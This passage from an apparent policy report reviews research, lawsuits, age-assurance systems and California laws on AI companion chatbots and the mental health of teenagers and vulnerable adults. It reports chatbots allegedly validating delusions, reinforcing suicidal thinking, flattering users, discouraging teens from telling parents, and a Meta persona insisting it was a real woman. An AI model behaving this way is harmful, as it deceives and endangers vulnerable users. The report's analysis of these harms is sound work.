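|---|---|---|
| Quality of family relationships | 46.6 | 51.9 |
| Stress | 55.8 | 51.6 |
| Anxiety | 51.3 | 44.9 |

Adolescents with more stress, more anxiety and weaker family relationships tended to prefer the warm style. Those who preferred it also had weaker friendships than those who liked both styles equally. Parents' ratings of depression did not differ significantly.

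However, the adolescents who preferred the warm style made up two-thirds of those compared, and their average anxiety was close to normal. The anxiety gap arose mainly because the roughly 35 who preferred the machine-like style were unusually calm.

Preferring a warm chatbot is also not a harm. A worried 12-year-old may like a kind reply for the same reasons as anyone else, and may benefit. To show harm, researchers would have to let adolescents use both styles for some time and find that the warm one left some of them more dependent or withdrawn. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not directly show reliance on AI. The experiment does suggest that if warm chatbots turn out to be harmful, adolescents with more stress and weaker family relationships may be more exposed because they are more drawn to them.

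The machine-like chatbot was both less warm and more open about what it was, so the experiment doesn't show that chatbots for teenagers should sound like machines. Adolescents might have liked a kind chatbot that admitted it had no feelings. The researchers also conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, but this is weakly supported. The warm chatbot scored 0.41 points higher for helpfulness on a five-point scale. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was larger than the 0.31-point difference in trust, which was significant.

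### Following adolescents over time

Nagata and colleagues describe a longitudinal study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. Distressed adolescents became more dependent partly because they used AI to escape their feelings and to connect socially. If this is right, at least some of the link between dependence and distress in one-off surveys comes from distressed teenagers turning to chatbots rather than from chatbots causing distress.

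The study does not show that dependence is harmless. It could have missed an effect that was small, appeared only after the study ended, or was serious but limited to a few adolescents. Dependence on AI can also mean relying on it for schoolwork, which is very different from relying on a companion.

Other research points in the opposite direction. In the newsletter BrainPost, Lila Metko mentions a long-term study in which seeking social support from chatbots predicted greater loneliness. Both findings could be true, since unhappy people might turn to chatbots and some might then become lonelier. Nagata and colleagues also think the relationship may run both ways.

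Much less is known about suicide. Zuromski and colleagues reported in August 2026 that no prospective research had examined how chatbot conversations affect young people's suicide risk or their likelihood of seeking help and treatment.

Studies of chatbots built for health care include minors, but few are rigorous. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots*, found only nine that measured health-related outcomes for children or their caregivers, and six of those had no comparison group. In the largest, which covered 10,387 adolescents, average well-being rose from 39 to 54 on a 100-point scale, but people often start using a mental health service when they feel unusually bad, and many would have improved anyway.

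A pilot study in the review followed 20 rural LGBTQ+ adolescents who were depressed and socially isolated, and found no significant change in either problem after a week. With so few participants and so little time, it could have detected only a large improvement.

### Trials that found a benefit

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a trial of a chatbot designed for therapy. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students aged 18 to 32 to a chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list. Kai combines open conversation with exercises from established therapies, and licensed clinicians review conversations that its software flags as risky.

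After 12 weeks, Kai's users had less anxiety than either of the other groups and less depression than those on the waiting list. These advantages remained three months later among the 64% still in the study. But average anxiety fell by only 0.9 points on a 21-point scale among Kai's users. It rose by 1.2 points among those on the waiting list, so more than half of the difference between these two groups came from people on the list getting worse.

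Lonely students and those with little social support improved more with Kai than other students did. The loneliest used it about twice as much as the least lonely, and heavier use statistically accounted for the greater fall in anxiety among students with weaker relationships. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, heavier use was associated with worse outcomes. Participants in both trials chose how much to talk, so neither result proves that heavy use caused the outcomes. But the contrast makes it hard to treat hours of use alone as a sign of harm. It may matter more whether the chatbot guides someone through an anxiety exercise or only keeps them company.

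Kai's results may not apply to Replika or Character.AI, which have no clinician reviewing risky conversations. Most evidence that companion apps help people in serious trouble comes from those people's own accounts. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 30 volunteered that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Replika may have saved some of their lives, but a survey without a comparison group can't show how many would have recovered without it or how many other users got worse.

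Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the UBC trial, suggested that isolated older people might benefit more than students, who have many chances to meet others, but the evidence is inconclusive. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a review covering both robots and chatbots, pooled three randomised trials with 190 participants and found no significant effect on loneliness. The estimate was so imprecise that it was compatible with a very large benefit or a large harm. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older people living alone, in which frequent use of an AI smart speaker was linked to less loneliness two months later. The frequent users may have differed from the others in ways that also reduced their loneliness.

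### The people missing from the trials

All the randomised trials of companionship described above recruited adults or university students. The people of most concern are younger, more isolated or more seriously ill, and many talk to companions for much longer. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, or a little over three hours a week, just enough to qualify for Manoli and colleagues' survey of ChatGPT and Replika users. The trials also lasted weeks, whereas some adults interviewed about their companions had used them for years.

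Some of these gaps exist for good ethical reasons. Researchers can't randomly assign a suicidal 15-year-old to a companion that might encourage suicide. Shoshani and colleagues excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders, a common precaution that also leaves out people who might benefit greatly or be badly harmed. Research on minors usually requires a parent's permission, and a gay teenager who has not come out may be unable to ask for it without explaining why they confide in a chatbot.

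Comparing effects between groups also takes far more participants than measuring an average effect. If one participant in ten belongs to a particular group, a trial that needs 1,000 people to detect an average effect would need about 11,000 to detect a difference of the same size between the effect on that group and the effect on everyone else.

Existing studies are much smaller than that. About a quarter of Guingrich and Graziano's participants were bisexual, pansexual, gay, lesbian or queer. This was an unusually high share, but only about 46 people, split between Replika and word games. Kim and colleagues' study included 15 autistic adolescents. Neither study could reliably show whether a companion affects these groups differently.

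Companies may replace a chatbot before researchers can recruit thousands of people, follow them and publish the results. OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, the model used in the MIT trial, less than five months after the trial's results appeared.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of this research, concludes that studies have documented dependency-like use in some groups but have not established how much of this use AI companions cause in the population as a whole.

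Some trials could include teenagers without exposing them to new risks. Researchers could recruit those who already use a companion every day and give half of them, chosen at random, a version with stronger safeguards or help cutting down. But requiring a parent's permission would still exclude some teenagers.

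## Deaths, injuries and lawsuits

Research trials exclude many of the people at greatest risk, so what the public knows about deaths and severe injuries comes mainly from bereaved families, journalists, doctors and court papers. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, gives only the claimant's side. Most of these cases have settled or not yet reached trial, so no jury has weighed the evidence in them.

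### Three deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, had long and intimate conversations with characters on Character.AI and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that an emotionally manipulative chatbot had drawn her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*).

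The companies asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She did not rule on whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death, and no court will do so in his case. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) links to a CNN report from January 2026 that Character.AI and Google were settling. Jones dates the settlement and dismissal to October 2026, so the agreement may have taken months to complete. Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid the cost of a trial, so the settlement doesn't show that the allegations were true.

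Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, had been using ChatGPT rather than a companion app. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, they allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and at times discouraged him from telling his family.

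OpenAI said in court that November that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. It argued that a full reading of his chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Outside court, the company promised stronger protections for teenagers and easier access to emergency services.

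Both descriptions of the chat history could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still say something dangerous. OpenAI has acknowledged that this can happen in long conversations. Raine's personal history makes it harder to show that he would have lived without ChatGPT, but it also made him a vulnerable user.

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. Reuters reported in August 2025 that he had exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. In transcripts that his family gave to Reuters, the persona assured him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He set out to meet it in March 2025, fell on his way to the train and died of his injuries. Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real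 people.

The transcripts show the persona's messages to him, but they can't show whether he would have stayed at home if those messages had disclosed that it was a chatbot. An age limit or a suicide filter would not have protected him, because he was an adult who wanted to meet someone, but a rule requiring every persona to disclose that it is a chatbot might have.

### Other adults, and a boy with no known history

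Several lawsuits allege that chatbots agreed with adults' delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Soelberg's estate claims that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The executor of her estate had already sued separately.

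In July 2026, a disabled man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI over his suicide attempt. He claims that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking, as Carroll (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*. The allegation resembles what Weilnhammer and colleagues found with simulated users who had mania. Their findings make his account more plausible but can't confirm what happened in his conversations.

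Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, had no history of mental health problems, and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents his family. The group says ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

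Those words would be harmless in almost any other conversation. If the family's account is right, a system that screened for a diagnosis or a history of distress would have found neither in Habib's case, and one that screened for alarming words might have missed much of the conversation. However, the account comes from his father and his lawyers, and short extracts from a long exchange can mislead in either direction.

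### What the reviews of cases counted

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, covering 36 cases. Among articles that gave both the person's age and the outcome, 19 of the 21 about minors described a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults aged 18 to 64. All ten articles about Character.AI concerned minors.

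These figures count articles, so a death that five newspapers covered could count five times. They don't show that 90% of harmed teenagers die, or that teenagers are more likely than adults to come to harm. The search terms included phrases such as "ChatGPT suicide", which would also have favoured articles about the worst outcomes.

The articles provided little independent evidence. The researchers recorded the main type of evidence for 61 of the 71 articles. Of those 61, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one on police or medical records. Only four of the 71 articles mentioned another possible explanation for what happened.

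Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed reports from people who had contacted a support group, the Human Line Project. Of these, 95 came from people who said a chatbot had harmed their mental health and 90 from relatives, partners or friends. The findings differed greatly from news coverage.

| | News articles (Chung and colleagues) | Support group (Morrin and colleagues) |
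|---|---|---|
| What was counted | 71 articles about 36 cases | 185 personal reports |
| About someone under 18 | 30% | 7% |
| Described a death | 66% of those with a recorded severity | 2% (suicides only) |
| Involved ChatGPT | 72% | 68% |
| Involved Character.AI | 14% | 8% |

Four of the 90 reports that people made about someone else described a death. The median age was 35, and only one of those 90 reports concerned a minor. Clinicians who read the reports found signs of delusions in 55%, and in about half of those, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Social isolation was a common outcome (57%), and companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot (20%).

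Of the reports, 32% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis and 12% a neurodevelopmental one, such as autism. Those figures are probably too low, because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about diagnoses. Among people reporting for themselves, the shares were 55% and 22%. People with these diagnoses may have been at higher risk, or may have been more likely to find a support group and fill in its form.

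Where dates were available, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and ChatGPT began drawing on earlier chats. Morrin and colleagues note that the timing might only reflect growing use of chatbots.

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, by Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), brings together some of the cases that doctors have also published. One series described 38 patients of a psychiatric service whose chatbot use was associated with new or worsening symptoms, including delusions, self-harm and eating disorders. Their median age was 28, and 39% were female. Another series described three autistic people, aged 14, 17 and 30, who deteriorated after long and intensive chatbot use. One of them died by suicide. Neither series had a comparison group, so they can't show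 whether autistic people or psychiatric patients are at greater risk than others.

The 35 "cases" that Abesadze and colleagues refer to are publications, including a survey of 1,004 students, opinion articles and the news review by Chung and colleagues. One of the case reports, about a 56-year-old man with persecutory delusions, appears to describe Soelberg. Adding up the totals from different reviews would therefore count some people twice.

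### Who is missing from the cases

Lawsuits strongly influence which cases become news. Of the 45 articles in which Chung and colleagues recorded whether there was legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Journalists can get names, a story and often a chat transcript from a complaint, so people whose families can't or won't sue are less likely to appear in the news.

Severe cases are more likely to lead to lawsuits. A lawyer who is paid a share of any damages has good reason to take on a death, but little reason to represent someone who grew lonelier over a year. Harm from over-restriction is even less likely to reach court, because the transcript of a chatbot refusing to help may contain nothing shocking.

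News coverage also favours cases involving young people. A bereaved parent can often get into their child's phone, has the legal standing to sue, and attracts public sympathy. But parents whose teenager survived a psychotic episode may avoid publicity to protect the child's future. This could explain why so few of the news articles described teenagers who were harmed and survived.

Marginalised users may also be missing from the lawsuits for other reasons. An immigrant without legal status may be afraid to go to court. A transgender teenager who has left home may have no relative who knows about the chatbot. If the parents did find the conversations, they might not want to make them public. An isolated widower may have nobody to look through his messages.

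The available records are not enough to measure these gaps. Chung and colleagues' tables include two articles about transgender people but have no category for race or sexual orientation. The Human Line Project's form for relatives and friends had questions about age, gender and location, but not race or sexuality. The review of news covered only articles in English and French, most of them American. The small number of gay, Black or disabled people in well-known cases is therefore not evidence that companions are safe for them.

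### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Garcia's suit led to many more against Character.AI. Kentucky's attorney general also sued, and an unredacted version of that complaint, made public in October 2026, alleges that chatbots encouraged users, some of them apparently children, to starve and injure themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). The conversations took place in 2025. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour after the company added safeguards, but one journalist's attempts are a weak test.

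Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in its announcement, quoted in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). Bankruptcy normally halts private suits for money and leaves the claimants to compete with other creditors. Governments can usually continue suits to enforce consumer law, but families may now find it harder to get a ruling against the company.

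The app itself is likely to survive. Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform, its models and its brand with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. Character.AI says that the new owner is committed to maintaining its safety standards.

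The sale of Character.ai's platform includes 21 million user accounts, and state regulators were contesting it ahead of a December court hearing, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Jones reports that state attorneys general asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. In a consumer group's test, one of the company's chatbots posed as a therapist and promised to keep anything the user shared "just between you and me". The sale could especially worry closeted users who believed such a promise.

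### Private suits against OpenAI

In February 2026, a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI so that one court could handle their common questions (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). More people are suing, but that doesn't show that chatbots became more dangerous during the year.

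The suits involve adults as well as teenagers. Tech Justice Law filed two for adults on the same day as the Habib case. It says that both developed psychosis after months of manipulation by ChatGPT and are now recovering. One had wanted to communicate with a dead relative or friend, and the other a reliable source of information. A system that looked for people at risk might have missed the second claimant, because wanting reliable information is hardly a sign of vulnerability.

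The few known rulings have been mostly procedural. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate while the related state cases proceeded, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. He decided only that the state cases would not resolve every claim. No ruling on whether ChatGPT caused a user's death appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

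### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns. The eight states used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The complaints should therefore not count as eight independent investigations.

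The main charge is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The states say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that ChatGPT coached some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. According to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Arizona adds that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. Some plaintiffs also accuse the company of collecting children's data unlawfully and of doing too little to find out which users are children.

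The states' suits allege that ChatGPT harmed vulnerable adults by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice, but they focus most on children. They also include claims well outside companionship, about tax advice and autonomous agents hacking other companies. The states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works.

OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. This is a partial answer at best, because protections for teenagers do nothing for an adult with delusions, and a product can have more safeguards than its competitors and still not have enough.

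Oregon's attorney general filed another suit over child safety in November, according to *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (Campbell, 2026).

The eight October suits rely mainly on consumer protection law, which generally concerns whether a company misled people. A state might therefore win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, and a victory would not show that teenagers are at greater risk than adults. But if the courts order OpenAI to hand over internal records, these might show how often its safeguards fail and for whom, which no single family's chat history can reveal.

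### Cause and frequency

A well-documented case can show that a type of harm is possible and how it happened. Wongbandue's transcripts, for instance, show that a persona can insist it is human to a man who may be unable to tell that it isn't. One such case is enough reason to check other products for the same fault.

Individual cases can't show how common the harm is. Morrin and colleagues cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If these users died by suicide at roughly the worldwide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, there would be about 81,000 suicides among them each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Chatbot use shortly before a death is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot contributed. With so many users, chatbots could also contribute to thousands of deaths that nobody connects with them, so we can't infer an upper limit on the number of people harmed from the 33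 lawsuits.

The content of the conversations is better evidence than their timing. If a chatbot urged someone to do something and they did it soon afterwards, the chatbot probably played some part. Even then, nobody can know for certain whether they would have done it anyway.

In one published clinical case that Abesadze and colleagues describe, a 26-year-old woman came to believe she was communicating with a dead relative, and GPT-4o told her she was not crazy. She had also gone about two nights without sleep and had been taking stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis, so it is hard to isolate the chatbot's role. Her symptoms later returned when she was still using the chatbot but had stopped taking her medication, so the cause of the relapse is also unclear.

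The other patient, a 19-year-old man with psychosis, called his chatbot Noah and considered it the only one who understood him. It agreed with his fears about medication, and he stopped taking his antipsychotic drugs. He improved after doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, taught him about his illness and the risks of the chatbot, and helped him reconnect with other people. He already had psychosis, so the chatbot probably did not cause it, but it may well have prolonged his illness by helping persuade him to stop treatment.

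## Age checks, teen versions and the laws behind them

Companies and legislators have responded to the deaths of teenagers mainly by giving minors different settings from adults. OpenAI wrote in its plans for age checks that ChatGPT should respond differently to a 15-year-old than to an adult, and that the company puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict. The tests with children's questions suggest that responding differently can help, since models did much better once researchers stated the child's age. Outside these tests, companies have to find out users' ages themselves, and every method either makes mistakes or requires personal information.

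### From a typed birthday to a face scan

The simplest check is to ask for a date of birth, but a child who lies gets the adult settings. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, says Character.AI checks age this way and warns that users can easily enter a false date.

When users give their age truthfully, the answer stays on file. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people had declared an age under 18 on 2.1 million American Character.AI accounts. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their chats were part of the bankruptcy sale, to which 42 attorneys general objected.

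Age prediction is meant to identify children who lie about their age. OpenAI introduced it in January 2026 and planned to extend it to the EU some weeks later, according to *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026). A model uses signals such as the general topics of conversation, the times of day when the person is active and how long the account has existed to estimate whether the account belongs to a minor. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the estimate can override the date of birth on file. The estimate can also change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for a year may later be switched to the teen settings.

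An adult who disagrees with the estimate can prove their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but never the ID. Users whom the system has only flagged can keep using ChatGPT without this check, but they stay in the teen version.

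Claude has no teen version, so mistaking an adult for a minor has more serious consequences there. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* explains that the adult loses the account and must pass a check run by Yoti, another outside company, to get it back.

Character.AI announced a similar sequence in 2025. It would check account data first, then ask anyone who disputed the result for a selfie, and ask for an ID only if the selfie failed. That November, PiunikaWeb (2025) found users in Brazil, New Zealand and Canada who had seen no checks. Some American adults hadn't seen any either, but that may only mean the system had correctly judged them to be adults.

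### Who ends up on the wrong side

In an invented example, a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of which belong to minors. Its age prediction flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

| | Accounts | Placed in the teen version | Left in the adult version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Adults | 900,000 | 45,000 | 855,000 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 135,000 | 865,000 |

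The system misses 10,000 minors and wrongly places 45,000 adults in the teen version. It classifies 95% of adults correctly, but adults still make up a third of the accounts in the teen version because they outnumber minors nine to one overall.

The company can lower the cut-off and flag accounts on weaker evidence, but while this will catch some of the missing 10,000, it will also restrict more than 45,000 adults. OpenAI has chosen to lean that way, saying in its announcement of parental controls, *Presentazione dei controlli parentali* (2025), that it would apply teen settings whenever it was unsure of a user's age. That seems reasonable for an adult who uses ChatGPT to tidy up spreadsheets and would hardly notice, but an adult with a romantic companion could lose the relationship overnight.

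The invented figure for missed minors is close to a real one. OpenAI's system classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder, summarising a Wall Street Journal report. With roughly 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would leave about 12 million with adult settings. The figure comes from discussions of a planned "Adult Mode" for erotic content. OpenAI's well-being advisers reportedly opposed the mode unanimously, and the company postponed it. OpenAI may have improved the system since.

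There seems to be no comparable figure for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teen version and objected to giving up their privacy to get out, but it doesn't say how many. If ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults among them, it would restrict 40 million people.

**If a company publishes only an overall error rate, readers also can't tell whether the system gets one group wrong more often.** Suppose that 90,000 of the adults in the invented example belong to a group that the system flags twice as often as other adults, while the average stays at 5%. The group's rate is then 9.1% and everyone else's is 4.5%. The group makes up 10% of all adults but 18% of restricted adults, or about 8,200 of the 45,000.

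Appeals could widen the gap. If 80% of the other restricted adults proved their age but only half of the group's restricted adults did, about 11,500 adults would remain in the teen version, and 36% of them would belong to the group.

A system that estimates age from topics and hours of use may underestimate the age of an autistic adult who talks mostly about cartoons, or a 30-year-old studying for school exams late at night. If a user submits an ID, it must show their full name, and Persona checks that their selfie matches the photo. A transgender adult's ID may show a former name and a photo that no longer resembles them. Someone without documents can't use this route, though in many countries a selfie may be enough.

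All of this is conjecture, because no chatbot company appears to have published its age-prediction errors by race, disability or writing style. There is better evidence about estimating age from faces. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs that estimate age from a photo and found that errors were almost always larger for women than for men, and that accuracy also varied with people's region of birth. The selfie check meant to correct a wrong guess may therefore also be less accurate for some groups than for others.

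### What teenagers get instead

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the most developed teen version of a general-purpose chatbot, which the company launched on 18 August 2026. This version applies to users who say they are 13 to 17 and those the system estimates to be under 18. Much of it concerns schoolwork. For example, if a teenager seems to want a quick answer to a homework question, ChatGPT may steer them towards working through it step by step.

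The safety rules cover self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit content. They also cover companionship, so ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Earlier rules focused on blocking romantic and sexual role-play and would have missed the gradual attachment that teenagers describe on Reddit.

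Meta and Character.AI have gone further by removing teenagers' access to companions. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) originally announced controls that would let parents block Meta's AI characters. In a January 2026 update, Meta said it would pause teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until it had built a new version. The pause also covers people who gave an adult birthday but whom Meta suspects of being younger. Teenagers can still use Meta's general assistant.

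Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s on 25 November 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the company gave them just under four weeks' notice, during which it limited chats to two hours a day and lowered the limit as the date approached. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters.

There is little evidence on whether these restrictions work. In tests by Mock and colleagues, instructions to protect teenagers reduced chatbots' failures but left many, so a teen version can be a real improvement and still fail often. OpenAI now publishes results from its own tests against teen-specific standards. These tests cover what the model says in difficult cases, and can't show whether teenagers sleep better, see more of their friends or come to less harm.

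Character.AI's ban leaves some gaps. Internet Matters found characters on the site based on the sex offenders Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell. Under-18s couldn't talk to them but could still read their opening messages, which can contain disturbing scenarios. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the ban when it was announced, while others doubted the company's age checks. The 2.1 million accounts with a declared age under 18 don't show whether those checks work, because many may be inactive or used only for stories, and any teenagers who evaded the ban by lying about their age would not be among them.

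### Parental controls and the risk of exposure

A parent can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's if the teenager accepts. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists what the parent can then do, including blocking ChatGPT at certain hours and turning off memory or voice. The parent can't read the conversations. Either can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent receives a notice if the teenager does.

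Linking also turns on safety alerts. Trained reviewers look at conversations that suggest serious self-harm or disordered eating and decide whether to notify the parent. OpenAI also tells parents when it permanently closes a teenager's account over violence. An alert briefly describes the type of concern without quoting the chat. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms but considers that better than staying silent.

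Leaving the chat out of the alert protects some secrets, but perhaps not the most dangerous ones. The 16-year-old boy in the earlier example has a father who has said he would throw out a gay son, and who insists on linking their accounts. One night the boy tells ChatGPT that he wants to die because his father would never accept him. A reviewer rightly sees an emergency, and the father receives a message about self-harm that gives no reason. He asks his son for the reason and then for the phone, where he could read the chat.

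The same alert might save the boy's life, but it goes to the person he is afraid of, so the solution can't simply be to send fewer alerts. When the controls came out, Tech Edition (2025) noted that OpenAI had not explained what it would do if a parent was the source of the danger. The company's current help page doesn't mention an exception for this either.

Meta planned to give parents routine "insights" into the topics their children discuss with its AI characters and general assistant. This could expose more teenagers, more often, than alerts sent only in emergencies. A label such as "school" reveals little, but one that referred to sexuality or gender could out a teenager who had only asked a question. The risk therefore depends heavily on how broad the labels are.

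No published study appears to have counted how often alerts expose a teenager's sexuality or gender identity, or how often they prevent a suicide attempt. Teenagers with hostile parents can refuse to link their accounts, and many probably do. This avoids the exposure, but it also means no one is alerted, even if an aunt or a teacher would have helped.

### California's two laws

California has passed the most detailed rules so far. The first law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. That could include a general-purpose chatbot, although the law exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants.

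SB 243 requires every operator, whatever its users' ages, to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also say that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps against sexual content. An operator can therefore avoid these extra duties by not learning its users' ages.

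Another provision requires the operator to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if "a reasonable person" would otherwise be misled, a standard built around the average user. Thongbue Wongbandue, who died on his way to meet a Meta persona, was cognitively impaired. Someone like him can believe a persona that a reasonable person would see through, and the rule would then require no disclosure.

From July 2027, SB 243 also requires each operator to report how many crisis referrals it made in the previous year. Operators do not have to break the number down by group, so the reports will not show whether disabled users received more than their share. They also will not show whether the referrals helped.

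The second law, SB 1119, is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 with 12 other child safety bills, and its main safeguards apply from July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), it closes the loophole about knowing a user's age. An operator must either determine each user's age, starting with a signal from the phone's operating system or app store, or apply the protections meant for children uniformly to all users.

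If an operator admits minors, it must switch off push notifications for them and limit their use to one hour per session and two hours a day. It must also stop the chatbot from using past conversations, though it can leave this feature on for 16- and 17-year-olds if it has effective safeguards. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. ChatGPT currently leaves memory on by default for teenagers with linked accounts in most places and restricts access by time only if the parent asks, so OpenAI will probably have to change both.

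SB 1119 also targets the features that make companions hard to leave. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, flattering excessively, discouraging breaks or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. All of these can harm adults too, but the law gives them no such protection.

When an operator detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the California law lets it either notify a parent whose account is linked or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The operator must not notify the parent if that would risk serious harm to the child, and if it does notify the parent, it must tell the child. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes this less precisely as a requirement to alert parents if the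 operator detects a threat of self-harm.

This exception could protect the boy with the hostile father, but only if somebody at the company recognises the danger from a few messages. It also doesn't cover every alert. If an operator knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable, with no exception for a dangerous home. The operator must then keep the relevant chats for at least three years. Parents keep any existing right to request their child's data, so they might still obtain the transcript that the alert left out.

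Neither law names any vulnerable group besides minors, but SB 1119 lists unlawful discrimination among the harms an operator must assess and reduce. An auditor could therefore check whether a chatbot gives gay or disabled children worse replies, though the audit reports sent to the attorney general are confidential.

### Rules elsewhere

Other governments also organise their rules mostly around age, with two partial exceptions.

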